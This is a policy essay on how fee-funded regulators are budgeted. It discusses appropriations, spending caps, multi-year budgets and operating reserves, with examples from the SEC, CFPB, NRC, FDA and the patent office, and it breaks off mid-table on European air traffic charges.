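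In March 2026, the patent office's director, Squires (2026), thanked Congress in testimony for continuing to let the office spend "all anticipated fee collections". The office forecasts its fees and Congress appropriates that amount, whereas at the FCC, Congress picks a total first and the fees are set to match it. If more people apply for patents, the patent office's budget rises with the forecast, so the elasticity is close to 1 even though the money goes through an appropriation.

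That may be reasonable for an office that has to examine every application it receives, because its workload grows with its fees. In some years before 2011, Congress let the office use only part of what it collected. Officials told GAO that this was one reason they couldn't hire enough examiners, and by 2012 the backlog had passed 640,000 applications. A regulator that charges a fee on an industry's sales has a weaker case, because its work doesn't necessarily grow with sales.

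But an appropriation that tracks the fee forecast leaves another incentive in place, which is to grant patents. The office charges applicants less than the cost of examination and makes up the difference with later fees from the owners of granted patents, so it loses money when it refuses an application. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* notes that some critics argue that reliance on fees leads the office to approve invalid patents.

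Congress also has an accounting reason not to leave fees in a fund. If the office spends fees in the year it collects them, they offset that spending in the federal budget. According to GAO, fees that Congress releases in a later year count as new spending with no offset, so they compete with other programs for room in the budget. A legislature that plans to hold surplus fees for the regulator's later use should therefore decide how the budget will count them before the first surplus arrives.

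### What the legislature gains and the agency loses

GAO identifies six decisions that determine how much control Congress keeps over a fee. In each, Congress can keep more control or give the agency more flexibility.

| Decision | Choice that favours control | What the agency loses |
|---|---|---|
| How to set fee rates | Write them into law | Quick changes when costs change |
| What lets the agency use the fees | A further appropriation | Access to money as it arrives |
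| How long the money lasts | One year, or a fixed number of years | The ability to save for a bad year |
| What the money may pay for | A narrow list of activities | The ability to move staff to new problems |
| How much the agency may use | A dollar limit | Money for extra work that comes with extra fees |
| What the agency must report | More reports and consultation | Staff time |

Only two of these decisions, requiring an appropriation and setting a dollar limit, do much to separate a regulator's budget from the industry's growth. Narrow purposes and short deadlines give the legislature more control, but a regulator that can spend its fees only on inspections still gains if a larger industry brings in more money for inspections. A designer who mainly wants to break the link with growth can set a strict dollar limit while allowing broad purposes and long deadlines. The FCC's fiscal 2026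 appropriation, for example, fixes the total but gives the agency until September 30, 2029 to use it.

Strict limits on how fees are spent can be expensive. US customs uses one import fee to fund a specific set of activities, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, its officers' work shifted towards security checks that were not on the list. Several other customs fees cover only certain kinds of inspection, so the agency has to track how its officers spend their time. At one port GAO visited, this tracking took up one full-time officer on every shift.

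A drawback of writing rates into law is that legislatures seldom change them. Before 2011, fees fixed by statute produced more than 80% of the patent office's revenue, and they had gone seven years without a review, apart from adjustments for inflation. Agencies can also neglect the rates they set. The US immigration service could change its fees but went nine years without a full review, and in 2007 it raised them by an average of 86%. Applications doubled in the month before the increase, adding to a backlog of 1.47 million.

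### Late budgets, diverted fees and political pressure

An agency that needs an appropriation can run out of authority to spend while it is still collecting fees. *Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission* (Seligman 2004) describes how the SEC came close to this in 1994, during a dispute in Congress over its fees. In August Congress passed a stopgap of $125 million, less than half of what the SEC needed, intending to add the rest later. But the White House budget office ruled that the SEC had to treat this as its budget for the whole year, which left it about $172 million short.

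Congress then made the extra money conditional on a separate bill raising the SEC's registration fees. The House passed that bill in late September, but it was the last major revenue bill of the session, and several senators held it up while they tried to attach unrelated measures. It became law on October 10. In the meantime the SEC had cut back inspections and enforcement, even though nothing had gone wrong with the markets or with fee collection.

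Savings from earlier years can protect an agency from this. The patent office stayed open on its reserves throughout the 43-day government shutdown that began in October 2025, as Squires told Congress. An agency that has to give up its surplus each year can't build up such reserves.

The second drawback is that legislatures may use the fees for something else. Nineteen Texas agencies must raise enough revenue to cover their costs, and most send any excess to the state's general fund. In 2016–17 the excess came to $365.6 million, according to the Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Clarify Cost-Recovery Requirements and Agency Fees to Improve Transparency and Efficiency* (2019). The State Securities Board accounted for $276.6 million of that. Its appropriation and other costs were about $19 million, and it collected about 15 times that. Most of its revenue comes from fees set by statute, which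 the board can't reduce.

The Texas board gains nothing from a boom in securities, as intended. But the state does gain, and legislators who rely on $276.6 million from the securities industry have a reason to dislike rules that would shrink it. The stake in growth has moved from the regulator to the legislature, which approves the regulator's budget and also writes the securities laws. The remedy is to combine treasury deposit with a budget-first fee, so that there is little surplus to divert. Texas does this for some programs, which must set their fees to raise only the appropriated amount.

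A legislature can also use the budget to influence policy. In 1995 a newly elected Congress wanted less regulation. One bill would have frozen the SEC's budget for five years and cut the number of commissioners from five to three, and in September a Senate committee approved a 20% budget cut. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, appointed a task force on simplifying disclosure, which in 1996 recommended abolishing 81 rules and 22 forms. The SEC received $301 million for the year instead of the $237 million in the Senate bill.

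Seligman thinks the task force may have helped Levitt in the budget negotiations, and that the SEC had to retreat to prevent more drastic legislation. The timing is consistent with this, but the House had already voted for a freeze rather than a cut, so the SEC might have avoided the worst without conceding anything. Its changes were also fairly minor, and the basic disclosure system survived. Still, the SEC now depended on politicians instead of the industry, and some of those politicians shared the aims of parts of the industry.

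### Whether the SEC should fund itself

Levitt asked Congress in 1993 to let the SEC fund itself from its own fees. The House passed a bill that would have allowed it, but the Senate did not. Levitt later called the idea "naive", because Congress would not give up control of the money.

Seligman makes the fullest case for it. A stock market boom brings more companies, more brokers and more opportunities for fraud, so the SEC needs more staff. But rising prices also make politicians less interested in supervision. From 1993 to 2000, the value of securities registered for sale rose from $868 billion to $2.3 trillion, while the SEC's staff positions rose only from 3,083 to 3,235. In fiscal 2001 the SEC fully reviewed 16% of companies' annual reports. Its last full review of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, was in 1991.

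Fees could have covered a larger budget, since they were about twice the SEC's budget in 1993 and more than five times its budget in 2001. Seligman points to an earlier decline in staff, from 1,678 employees in 1941 to 667 in 1955, which also preceded a rise in fraud. Two episodes are limited evidence, and the earlier one includes a world war, but the 1990s figures are hard to explain by a fall in the SEC's workload.

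His proposal is modeled on the Federal Reserve Board, which sets its own budget and charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks for it twice a year. The SEC would set its fees once or twice a year to recover its costs, and would hold a reserve to keep the fees steady. It would send Congress audited accounts every year, and Congress could still hold hearings and change the law.

The comparison with the Federal Reserve is weaker than it seems. The Federal Reserve lives mostly on interest from its bonds, whereas the SEC would depend on fees from the firms it supervises. Seligman's other precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and charges the companies whose accounts they audit. It has a safeguard that his plan for the SEC lacks, because the SEC has to approve its budget. Under his plan nobody outside the SEC would approve the total before the SEC charged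 it to the industry. (Congress later created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with money from outside the yearly appropriations, but it capped the amount.)

Defenders of legislative control cite the Constitution, which says that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The founders had seen European kings pay for wars without parliamentary consent, and they didn't want the executive to have its own income. Fee-payers have also raised a practical objection, telling GAO that agencies that set their own fees may inflate their costs or have little reason to hold them down. Legislators may not even know how much agencies collect in fees. At a 2016 House hearing, GAO's witness said the total was unknown and was not familiar with the White House figure of $534 billion that one member then cited.

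Kosar is sympathetic to this view, but found less cause for alarm than the hearing suggested. He compared how far Congress controlled the fees of three agencies in fiscal 2018, looking at their prices, reliance on fees and spending limits. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water in the West, got about 77% of its appropriation from special funds financed by users and land sales, but Congress still chose many of its projects and limited how many vehicles it could buy. The Food Safety and Inspection Service got only about 17% of its money from fees, yet Congress gave it hardly any instructions on how to use them.

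Three agencies are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a legislature can keep tight control of an agency that relies heavily on fees. They give less support to self-funding, because Congress controls the Bureau of Reclamation through appropriations, the same process Seligman wants the SEC to escape. He is right that yearly appropriations can leave a regulator short of staff in a boom, but a legislature could address that without letting the regulator approve its own budget. It could approve a budget for several years at a time, or have another outside body approve it.

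### Whether fees make a bigger budget easier to get

Even under full legislative control, fees may help a regulator get more money. When Congress limits total spending, as it did in the Budget Control Act of 2011, officials subtract offsetting collections before checking the total against the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service. An extra $10 million for a regulator that recovers its costs therefore uses up none of the limit, while the same increase for a tax-funded agency leaves $10 million less for other programs. Agencies know this, and both FERC's budget request and the SEC chairman's testimony stress that the agency is "deficit neutral".

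This gives the regulator an interest in having fees rather than in the industry's growth, but growth makes the fees easier to bear. Suppose a regulator asks for a 20% larger budget. If the fee base has also grown by 20%, the fee rate stays the same and firms have little to complain about. If the base has shrunk by 20%, the rate has to rise by 50%, and firms will probably lobby the legislature to refuse. A regulator that expects to need a larger budget would therefore prefer a growing industry, even though no formula ties its budget to the industry's size.

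The American cases suggest that this effect is real but easily outweighed. The patent office is the clearest case of a budget rising with fees, though there Congress openly follows the fee forecast. The FCC has asked for less in fiscal 2027, although the firms would have covered the whole amount either way. Its request would lower fee revenue by 4.3% to $398.3 million and cut staff from 1,404 to 1,294, according to TV Technology's *FCC Plans Spending, Regulatory Fee Revenue Reductions in FY 2027*. In the 1990s, the SEC collected several times its budget in fees, but Congress didn't fund many more staff.

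None of these cases isolates the effect of the fees, because party politics and workload were changing too. A better test would follow an agency's budget before and after Congress began to count its fees as an offset, and compare it with the budget of a similar agency whose fee treatment didn't change. Scandal did lead Congress to authorize a 66% increase in the SEC's budget in July 2002, when the market was down and Enron was bankrupt.

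## Cap what can be charged or spent

Yearly appropriations give a legislature close control, but they leave the regulator exposed to late budgets and to politicians who dislike its work. A cap is a looser form of control. The legislature writes a limit into law once, and the regulator decides its own budget below that limit:

budget = the smaller of what the regulator asks for and the cap.

A cap affects a regulator's budget only when the regulator asks for more than the cap allows. The budget then rises and falls with the cap, so whether the cap removes the regulator's stake in the industry's growth depends on what raises or lowers the cap.

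### Four kinds of cap

Suppose a regulator needs $12 million a year but has a cap of $10 million. Over the next year the industry's sales grow by 10%, from $1 billion to $1.1 billion, while prices rise by 3% and government spending rises by 4%.

| Cap | Limit this year | Limit next year | Budget elasticity when the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| Sum indexed to prices | $10 million | $10.3 million | 0 |
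| 0.001% of government spending of $1 trillion | $10 million | $10.4 million | About 0 |
| 1% of the industry's sales | $10 million | $11 million | 1 |

A cap set as a share of industry sales ties the regulator's income to the industry's growth again. With a cap of 1% and industry sales of $1 billion, a regulator that needs $12 million can collect only $10 million, even with a budget-first fee. If a safety rule then shrinks sales to $950 million, the regulator loses $500,000, as it would under a fixed 1% levy. If it needed only $8 million, sales could fall by 20% before the cap reduced its income. This kind of cap does the least harm when it is far above the regulator's needs, but then it also does little to restrain spending.

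A cap set as a share of profit can be worse. If the industry has sales of $1 billion and costs of $800 million, a cap of 5% of profit is $10 million. Suppose the safety rule again cuts sales by 5% and costs stay the same. Profit falls to $150 million and the cap to $7.5 million. A 5% fall in sales therefore cuts the regulator's maximum budget by 25%, an elasticity of 5. Even a rule that left sales unchanged but cost firms $20 million to follow would lower the cap by $1 million. The EU uses a cap of this kind, charging a large online platform no more than 0.05% of the platform's worldwide net income.

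A cap set as a share of a broader quantity, such as national income, gives the regulator little stake in the industry's growth only if the industry is a small part of that quantity. If the industry produces 5% of national income, a 10% rise in its output raises the cap by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.05. The broader quantity can also fall for reasons unrelated to the regulator's work, which lowers the cap.

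### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cap

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer finance. The CFPB gets the money for its running costs from the Federal Reserve, not from the firms it oversees. Each quarter its director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount, up to a yearly cap.

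From fiscal 2013, the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). Those expenses were already known to be $4.98 billion, so the law in effect set a dollar amount, $597.6 million. The cap then rose each year with an index of employment costs for state and local government workers, and reached $785 million in fiscal 2024.

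The CFPB's cap was therefore an indexed sum rather than a share of the Federal Reserve's current expenses. It would not rise if consumer lending doubled, or if the Federal Reserve's own costs did. *Agency Taxation* (DeMuth 2015) reports that those costs had grown to about $6 billion by 2015. A cap of 12% of current expenses would have been about $720 million that year, and the CFPB would have gained whenever the Federal Reserve hired more people.

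For most of its history the CFPB stayed below the cap, though it came closer over time. It requested $729 million for fiscal 2024 and planned to spend $811 million in fiscal 2025, when it expected a cap of $823 million. An agency can come to treat a limit as a target, and the CFPB may have been doing so. But its spending on operations, adjusted for rising costs, did not pass its 2017 level until 2024.

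Opponents argued that the arrangement violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*, that the law authorizing the transfers is a valid appropriation, even though Congress does not vote on the money each year.

The ruling didn't resolve the political objection. DeMuth had called the CFPB's funding "an entitlement for a regulatory agency" and warned that Congress could use the Federal Reserve's profits to create many more such agencies. He had a point about the cost, because the Federal Reserve normally sends its surplus to the Treasury. A dollar for the CFPB therefore costs taxpayers the same as a dollar from an appropriation, but it gets less scrutiny.

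### How Congress cut the cap in 2025

The Supreme Court had left Congress free to change the cap, and in July 2025 Congress lowered it from 12% to 6.5% of the 2009 expenses. It used reconciliation, an expedited procedure for budget bills. The House and Senate had considered deeper cuts.

| Version | Share of 2009 expenses | Indexed from | Cap for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 law | 12% | 2013 | $823 million |
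| House bill, May 2025 | 5% | 2025 | $249 million |
| First Senate draft, June 2025 | 0% | Not applicable | $0 |
| Law passed in July 2025 | 6.5% | 2013 | $446 million |

The Senate committee dropped its 0% version after the Senate's parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules on what a reconciliation bill may contain. Keeping the index adjustments since 2013 was worth about $122 million a year to the CFPB, because 6.5% of the unadjusted $4.98 billion is $324 million.

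The final cut still lowered the CFPB's maximum funding by 46%. Congress could make a cut that large without deciding which of the bureau's duties to drop, because the cap was a single percentage.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's earnings

The cap limits how much the CFPB can receive but doesn't guarantee it any money. Under the 2010 law, the money comes "from the combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". In 2015, when DeMuth described this as a claim on the Federal Reserve's profits, those profits were more than $100 billion a year and the CFPB cost about $500 million, so it hardly mattered whether "earnings" meant revenue or profit.

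The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation, and by late 2022 the interest it owed to banks had pushed its expenses above its income. It kept paying the CFPB and recorded its losses as a "deferred asset", to be made up from later income, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In February 2025 President Trump fired the CFPB's director and put Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, in charge. Vought requested nothing for the next quarter, saying the CFPB had enough in reserve. By November the reserves were running out, and the Justice Department issued an opinion that "earnings" meant profits, so a Federal Reserve without profits could not pay the CFPB. Vought relied on that opinion to request nothing again. Fortune (2025) reported that the theory had circulated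 among conservative lawyers since the Federal Reserve's losses began, but that no court had tested it.

Three federal judges have rejected the theory. In December 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington ruled that an existing injunction against dismantling the CFPB required Vought to request enough money to run the agency. A California court ruled against the theory in March 2026. In September 2026, in a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia, Judge Ann Aiken held that "earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported that Aiken found the halt in funding unlawful and unconstitutional.

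The judges' reading matches what earlier CFPB directors and the Federal Reserve did for years. Allowing the CFPB to be paid only from the Federal Reserve's profits would cut off funding for consumer protection whenever interest rates rose far enough, and it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues, against the judges, that paying the CFPB out of revenue when there are no profits creates a constitutional problem of its own.

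The court orders have kept money coming to the CFPB, but not much. Vought requested nothing for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, $145 million for the second and $75.8 million for the third, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) asked for $51.7 million and said he thought the CFPB could do its job with much less. His requests for the year totaled $272.5 million.

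The cap for that year was $466.8 million, according to Mondaq's *CFPB tells President, Congress it will need $279.6 million*. Congress had nearly halved the cap, but the CFPB still requested less than it allowed. The CFPB's income therefore depended more on the person who decided how much to request than on the formula. Its staff fell from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026.

The CFPB has appealed the California ruling, according to Orrick's *CFPB files notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in funding dispute* (2026). In June 2026 an appeals court sent Vought's plan to cut about half of the remaining staff back to Judge Jackson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026).

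Both parties in Congress want to change the CFPB's funding again. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee support a bill to restore it in full and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee proposed in September to fund the CFPB through yearly appropriations (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*).

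The CFPB's income didn't depend on lenders' sales or on any lender's payments, so the agency was as independent of the industry as its funding could make it. The threat to the agency came from politicians. Anyone copying this funding design should specify whether the money comes from revenue or profit, and should require the head of the agency to request enough to carry out its legal duties.

### Nuclear fees and the cost of closed reactors

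The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has caps on its fees. Congress still appropriates its budget, and the caps limit how much of it the plants have to repay. The NRC charges for particular services, such as reviewing a licence application, and charges an annual fee to recover costs it can't assign to one plant.

The annual fee dates from 1986. Until then the NRC could charge only for services to a particular firm, which left taxpayers to pay for research and rule-writing. Congress told it to recover up to 33% of its budget from licensees. For 1987 the NRC worked out the fee in three steps:

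1. It added up the general costs of regulating operating reactors.
2. It took 33% of its budget and subtracted the fees it collected for services.
3. It divided the smaller of these two sums equally among the operating reactors.

The resulting fee was $950,000 per reactor. The holders of 31 reactor licences sued, arguing that a fee must cover a specific benefit to the firm that pays it, and that charging for general regulation amounted to a tax. They also thought it unfair that small plants paid as much as large ones. Judge Nies (1988) upheld the fee in *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States*. She wrote that Congress had deliberately gone beyond charges for specific benefits, and that the law gave the NRC enough guidance to be constitutional even if the charge was a tax. One of the three judges dissented. On fairness, the court noted with approval that the NRC was working on a range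 of fees.

A cap of 33% limits how much of the NRC's budget is paid by plants instead of taxpayers, but it doesn't limit the size of the budget. Congress raised the plants' share to about 100% in 1990, lowered it in steps to 90% by 2005, and returned it to about 100% from fiscal 2021 under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, apart from some excluded activities.

As GAO notes, charging a whole industry at regular intervals can give a regulator a stable income. But if some payers close and the regulator still needs the same total, the rest have to pay more. Suppose 100 reactors pay the NRC $950,000 each, for a total of $95 million, and ten of them close. To raise the same amount, the other 90 have to pay about $1.06 million each, 11% more. The number of operating reactors in the United States fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in late 2022, enough to raise an equal share of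 an unchanged total by 13%.

In practice the total should fall somewhat, since a closed reactor needs fewer inspections. But research and rule-writing cost much the same for 90 reactors as for 100. Higher fees may also help cause a struggling plant to close, which raises fees for the rest again.

The 2019 act addressed this by limiting the annual fee for an operating reactor, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation. This protects the remaining plants but puts the NRC's fee income at risk. If the limit in the example were $1 million, the 90 reactors would pay $90 million and leave $5 million uncovered. Each further closure would reduce income by $1 million, and each new reactor would add $1 million. Once a cap per payer binds, total income therefore depends on the number of payers, even if the cap is a fixed or indexed sum.

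Whenever fees fall, the wording of the appropriation determines who bears the loss. Unless taxpayers cover the missing $5 million, the regulator has a financial reason to avoid closures.

The act also limited the NRC's overheads, which the agency calls corporate support, to 30% of its budget request at first and 28% from fiscal 2025. This prevents the NRC from charging plants for an ever larger head office. However, a regulator can meet such a limit by reclassifying staff. The FCC's transfer of overhead staff to particular sectors shows how flexible the definition of overhead is. A percentage limit also tightens when other work shrinks. Under a 28% limit, if a $10 million regulator loses $2 million of inspection work, its overhead limit falls from $2.8 million to $2.24 million, though its rent and computer systems may cost the same.

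### How caps fail, and what to do about it

Inflation erodes a fixed cap. After ten years of 3% inflation, $10 million buys what $7.4 million buys today. If the CFPB's cap had not been indexed, it would have been 27% lower for fiscal 2025, even before Congress cut it.

A cap indexed to prices can gradually shrink a regulator's staff, because most regulators spend heavily on salaries, which often rise faster than prices. If prices rise by 3% a year and pay by 4%, the cap pays for about 9% fewer staff after ten years. The CFPB avoids most of this problem by using an index of public employees' pay and benefits. A regulator that competes with its industry for specialists might want an index of the industry's own pay, but that pay tends to rise in a boom, so the cap would again depend partly on the industry's growth.

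Surges of work are harder to plan for. If a regulator is already spending up to its $10 million cap and then needs $3 million to investigate a disaster, it has to take the money from ordinary inspections, perhaps when other plants or firms need closer attention. A permanently higher cap would cover the investigation but would also allow higher spending in quiet years.

A better approach is to define an emergency increase in the cap. For example, the law could let the cap rise by up to 30% for 12 months after a major accident, if an independent auditor agrees that the accident caused the extra work. The trigger should be an event or a measure of danger, such as the number of serious incidents, because a trigger based on sales would reward the regulator for the industry's growth. An automatic end date stops the increase from becoming part of the ordinary budget.

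The two American agencies have weaker versions of this. The 2019 act allowed the NRC to waive the limit on reactor fees for a year if it told Congress in writing that the limit might compromise safety. The waiver is quick, but the NRC itself decides whether it is justified. The CFPB's director can report to Congress that the cap is too low, but Congress must then pass a new law before the agency gets any more money. Vought made such a report in November 2025, putting the cost of complying with the injunction at $677.5 million for the year. The government's lawyers told the court that they didn't know whether Congress would approve any of it.

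A legislature can weaken a regulator by lowering its cap, whatever the formula, because the legislature that wrote the cap can rewrite it. Several members of Congress have introduced bills to set the CFPB's cap at $0, which would leave the agency with its legal duties but no money to carry them out. Vought himself urged a House panel to rein in the agency's funding further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

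The law can make such a cut slower and more visible. It could require a year's notice before a lower cap takes effect, or limit the fall to 5% a year, so that a 46% cut would take about 12 years. It could also require a published estimate of which inspections and investigations the regulator would have to stop. A later legislature could repeal these protections, but would have to do so openly.

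## Fix the budget for several years and hold a reserve

One budget bill cut the CFPB's maximum funding by 46%, and the SEC often doesn't learn what it may spend until months into the year. Such shocks become rarer if a legislature approves spending for several years at once. The regulator also has less to gain from the industry's growth, because a boom in the third year of a five-year budget doesn't raise what it can spend that year or in the next two.

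Fee income will still rise and fall in the meantime, while salaries and rent stay much the same. So a regulator with a multi-year budget also needs an *operating reserve*, which is money held back to keep spending steady when fee income falls short. At the end of each year,

closing reserve = opening reserve + fees collected − spending.

Suppose a regulator may spend $10 million a year for five years and starts with $2 million in reserve. The table shows the reserve at the end of each year, with and without a rule requiring the regulator to return any reserve above $3 million to the firms.

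| Year | Fees collected | Reserve, no ceiling | Reserve, $3 million ceiling | Returned to firms under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 million | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| 2 | $12 million | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $4 million | $2 million | $0 |
| 4 | $8 million | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $10 million | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

The regulator can spend its full $10 million every year in both cases, but with the ceiling its reserve is empty after year 4. Another bad year would then force it to cut staff unless it could raise the fee. A designer therefore has to decide how large the reserve should be, how the regulator refills it and what happens to any excess.

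### How much to hold

The reserve has to last until the regulator can change its fee and collect the new one:

reserve needed = monthly spending × plausible fall in fee income × months until a new fee brings in money.

A regulator that spends $10 million a year might lose 30% of its fee income and take eight months to notice the fall, publish a new rate and collect it. It would need a reserve of about $2 million, or roughly ten weeks of spending, to cover the shortfall. If the law fixed the fee rate for three years, the same fall could leave it $9 million short. It is therefore usually better to fix the budget for several years and recalculate the rate every year.

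The reserve should cover a plausible fall in fee income, including any fall caused by the regulator's own decisions. If a regulator might have to stop sales of a dangerous product, it needs enough money to get through the months that follow. Otherwise, it has a reason to delay the decision. It needs further money for sudden extra work, such as an accident investigation.

Agencies can also hold too much in reserve. GAO found that the US program for inspecting agricultural imports had based its reserve target on very unlikely events, including a halt to all inspections. This made the target unnecessarily high, and an oversized reserve takes money from a program's other needs. The Department of Agriculture agreed and changed the target.

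GAO advises agencies to align fees with costs before they rely on a reserve. If fees fall $500,000 short of costs every year, a $2 million reserve will run out in four years. An agency should also check that it has legal authority to keep the money, state what the reserve is for, and use data on its risks to justify a minimum and maximum balance.

The legislature can also limit access to the reserve. For example, it might release money only after a trigger such as a natural disaster, or only a percentage at a time, so that the agency can't spend it all at once. Firms will want a say in how fast the reserve grows, since they pay for it. The patent office slowed the growth of its reserve after the public and its advisory committee objected.

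### How US drug-review fees work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) has let it charge companies for part of the cost of reviewing new drugs. Congress has renewed the act every five years, most recently in 2022, and the current term covers fiscal 2023 to 2027.

For fiscal 2027, companies pay FDA $4,600,753 for each application that needs clinical data and an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Because FDA charges per application and per product, it gains nothing when a company sells more of an existing drug.

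The statute set a base amount for fiscal 2023 and a formula for the years after it. Each year FDA starts from the previous year's total, leaves out the reserve adjustment and certain project costs, and makes a series of additions. FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* gives the amounts for fiscal 2026:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base carried over from fiscal 2025 | $1,434.38 million |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | + $72.17 million |
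| Hiring and retention, a sum written into the law | + $4.00 million |
| Workload | + $0 |
| New positions agreed in 2022 | + $4.86 million |
| **Base for fiscal 2027** | **$1,515.41 million** |
| Operating reserve adjustment | + $0 |
| Direct costs of particular projects | + $40.63 million |
| **Target revenue for fiscal 2026** | **$1,556.04 million** |

FDA then splits the target between the two fees, with 20% from applications and 80% from products. It sets each fee by dividing its share by the number of payments expected, as in any budget-first fee.

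The law requires FDA to hold a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending. For fiscal 2026, one week's spending was $1,515.41 million ÷ 52, or $29.14 million, so the minimum was $291.4 million and the maximum $408.0 million. In the summer of 2025, FDA expected to end the fiscal year with $299.6 million, or 10.3 weeks' spending, so it did not adjust the fees. It would have had to raise fees to cover the difference if the forecast had been below the minimum, and lower them if the forecast had been above the maximum.

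FDA ended the year with $413.9 million, more than it had expected. It had started with $297.4 million, collected $1,457.9 million, recovered $18.3 million from old commitments and spent $1,359.7 million. It could use about $335 million of the balance, enough for 11.5 weeks of operations. The other $78.9 million came from fees collected before fiscal 2010 that exceeded the amounts in the appropriation acts, and FDA doesn't know whether it will ever be able to spend that money.

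A reserve can fall below its floor if the regulator relies on a forecast that turns out to be too high. FDA entered fiscal 2024 with $196.7 million in usable reserves, below its floor of $235.2 million, and fiscal 2025 with $218.5 million, below its floor of $275.8 million. It had added nothing to its 2024 fees to build the reserve and only $5.0 million to its 2025 fees, so its forecast for 2025 must have been about $52 million too high. A regulator that needs the full minimum should aim somewhat above it.

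A ten-week minimum looks about right. The largest shortfall in collections this term came in fiscal 2023, when FDA collected 6.7% less than planned, equal to about three and a half weeks of income. Late appropriations can also hold up most of the year's income, because product fees are due on October 1 or just after Congress passes an appropriation act allowing FDA to collect them, whichever is later. A shutdown as long as the 43-day one in 2025 would add about six weeks, bringing the total to 9.6 weeks.

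Before the law set a floor, a shortfall in fee income could quickly affect FDA's work. When fee income fell during the pandemic, FDA scaled back a contract for planning its staffing needs, according to Pink Sheet's *As Pandemic Delays Reduce PDUFA Revenues, US FDA Slows Fee-Related Spending*. That planning was supposed to help FDA predict demand.

Congress also added a rule to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money. FDA may use the fees only if it spends a minimum amount ($295.0 million for fiscal 2026) from other appropriations on drug review. This protects drug review, but if Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, FDA may have to cut other work to reach the minimum.

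### A workload adjustment lets industry size back in

The workload adjustment in the formula was zero for fiscal 2026, but it had raised the target in each of the three previous years. FDA applies the adjustment when it forecasts a lasting increase in applications and other submissions. This weakens the separation between FDA's funding and the industry's size, because when the industry develops more drugs, FDA gets more work and, through the adjustment, more money.

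Suppose a regulator spends 60% of its $10 million budget on reviewing applications, and its formula raises that part in proportion to the number of applications. If the industry and the number of applications both grow by 10%, the budget rises by $600,000, an elasticity of 0.6. If the formula also cuts the budget when applications fall, a safety rule that deters 5% of applicants costs the regulator $300,000.

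PDUFA's adjustment only goes up, so FDA doesn't lose money when applications fall. But each increase carries over into the next year's base even if the extra work goes away, so a temporary boom in applications would bring FDA extra money for the rest of the term.

In practice the workload adjustment has been one of the smaller reasons for the budget's growth. The base rose by 32% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2027, from $1,151.5 million to $1,515.4 million. FDA's yearly amounts show where the increase came from:

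| Reason | Added to the base | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | $195.9 million | 54% |
| New positions agreed in 2022 | $109.9 million | 30% |
| Workload | $37.1 million | 10% |
| Hiring and retention | $21.0 million | 6% |

Even the inflation adjustment is based partly on growth in FDA's own average pay and benefits, so higher pay this year leads to higher fees later. An index of pay across the public sector, like the one the CFPB uses, would avoid this.

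There is still a good case for adjusting the budget for workload. Like the patent office, the FDA has to handle every application it receives, so if applications increased, a fixed budget would mean longer waits for patients or less careful reviews. The case is weaker for a regulator that mostly chooses what to inspect, because it can put its staff where the danger is greatest.

More funding doesn't always lead to more staff. The 2022 renewal paid for 352 new positions over five years. FDA filled 151 of them in fiscal 2023 and 100 in 2024, but only 24 of a planned 82 in 2025. A larger workload adjustment would not have fixed that shortfall, because the positions were already funded.

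A safer adjustment would depend on measured hours of necessary work, lower the budget as well as raise it, and expire unless an outside body renewed it. The hours should exclude work the regulator can create for itself by inviting more applications. The regulator would still gain some money from growth, so the outside body should also be able to refuse an increase when spare staff could do the work.

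### How European air traffic charges share the risk

With a reserve, the regulator first covers a shortfall from the reserve, and the firms refill it later. European air traffic control uses a formula, set in advance, to divide a shortfall between the body that charges the fees and the firms that pay them.

Airlines pay for air traffic control according to how far they fly and how heavy their aircraft are. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/317, countries set the costs and forecast the traffic for a period of several years, such as 2025 to 2029. The unit rate is the cost divided by the forecast traffic. When actual traffic differs from the forecast, the regulation splits the gain or loss by bands:

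| Difference from forecast | Provider's share | Airlines' share |
|---|---|---|
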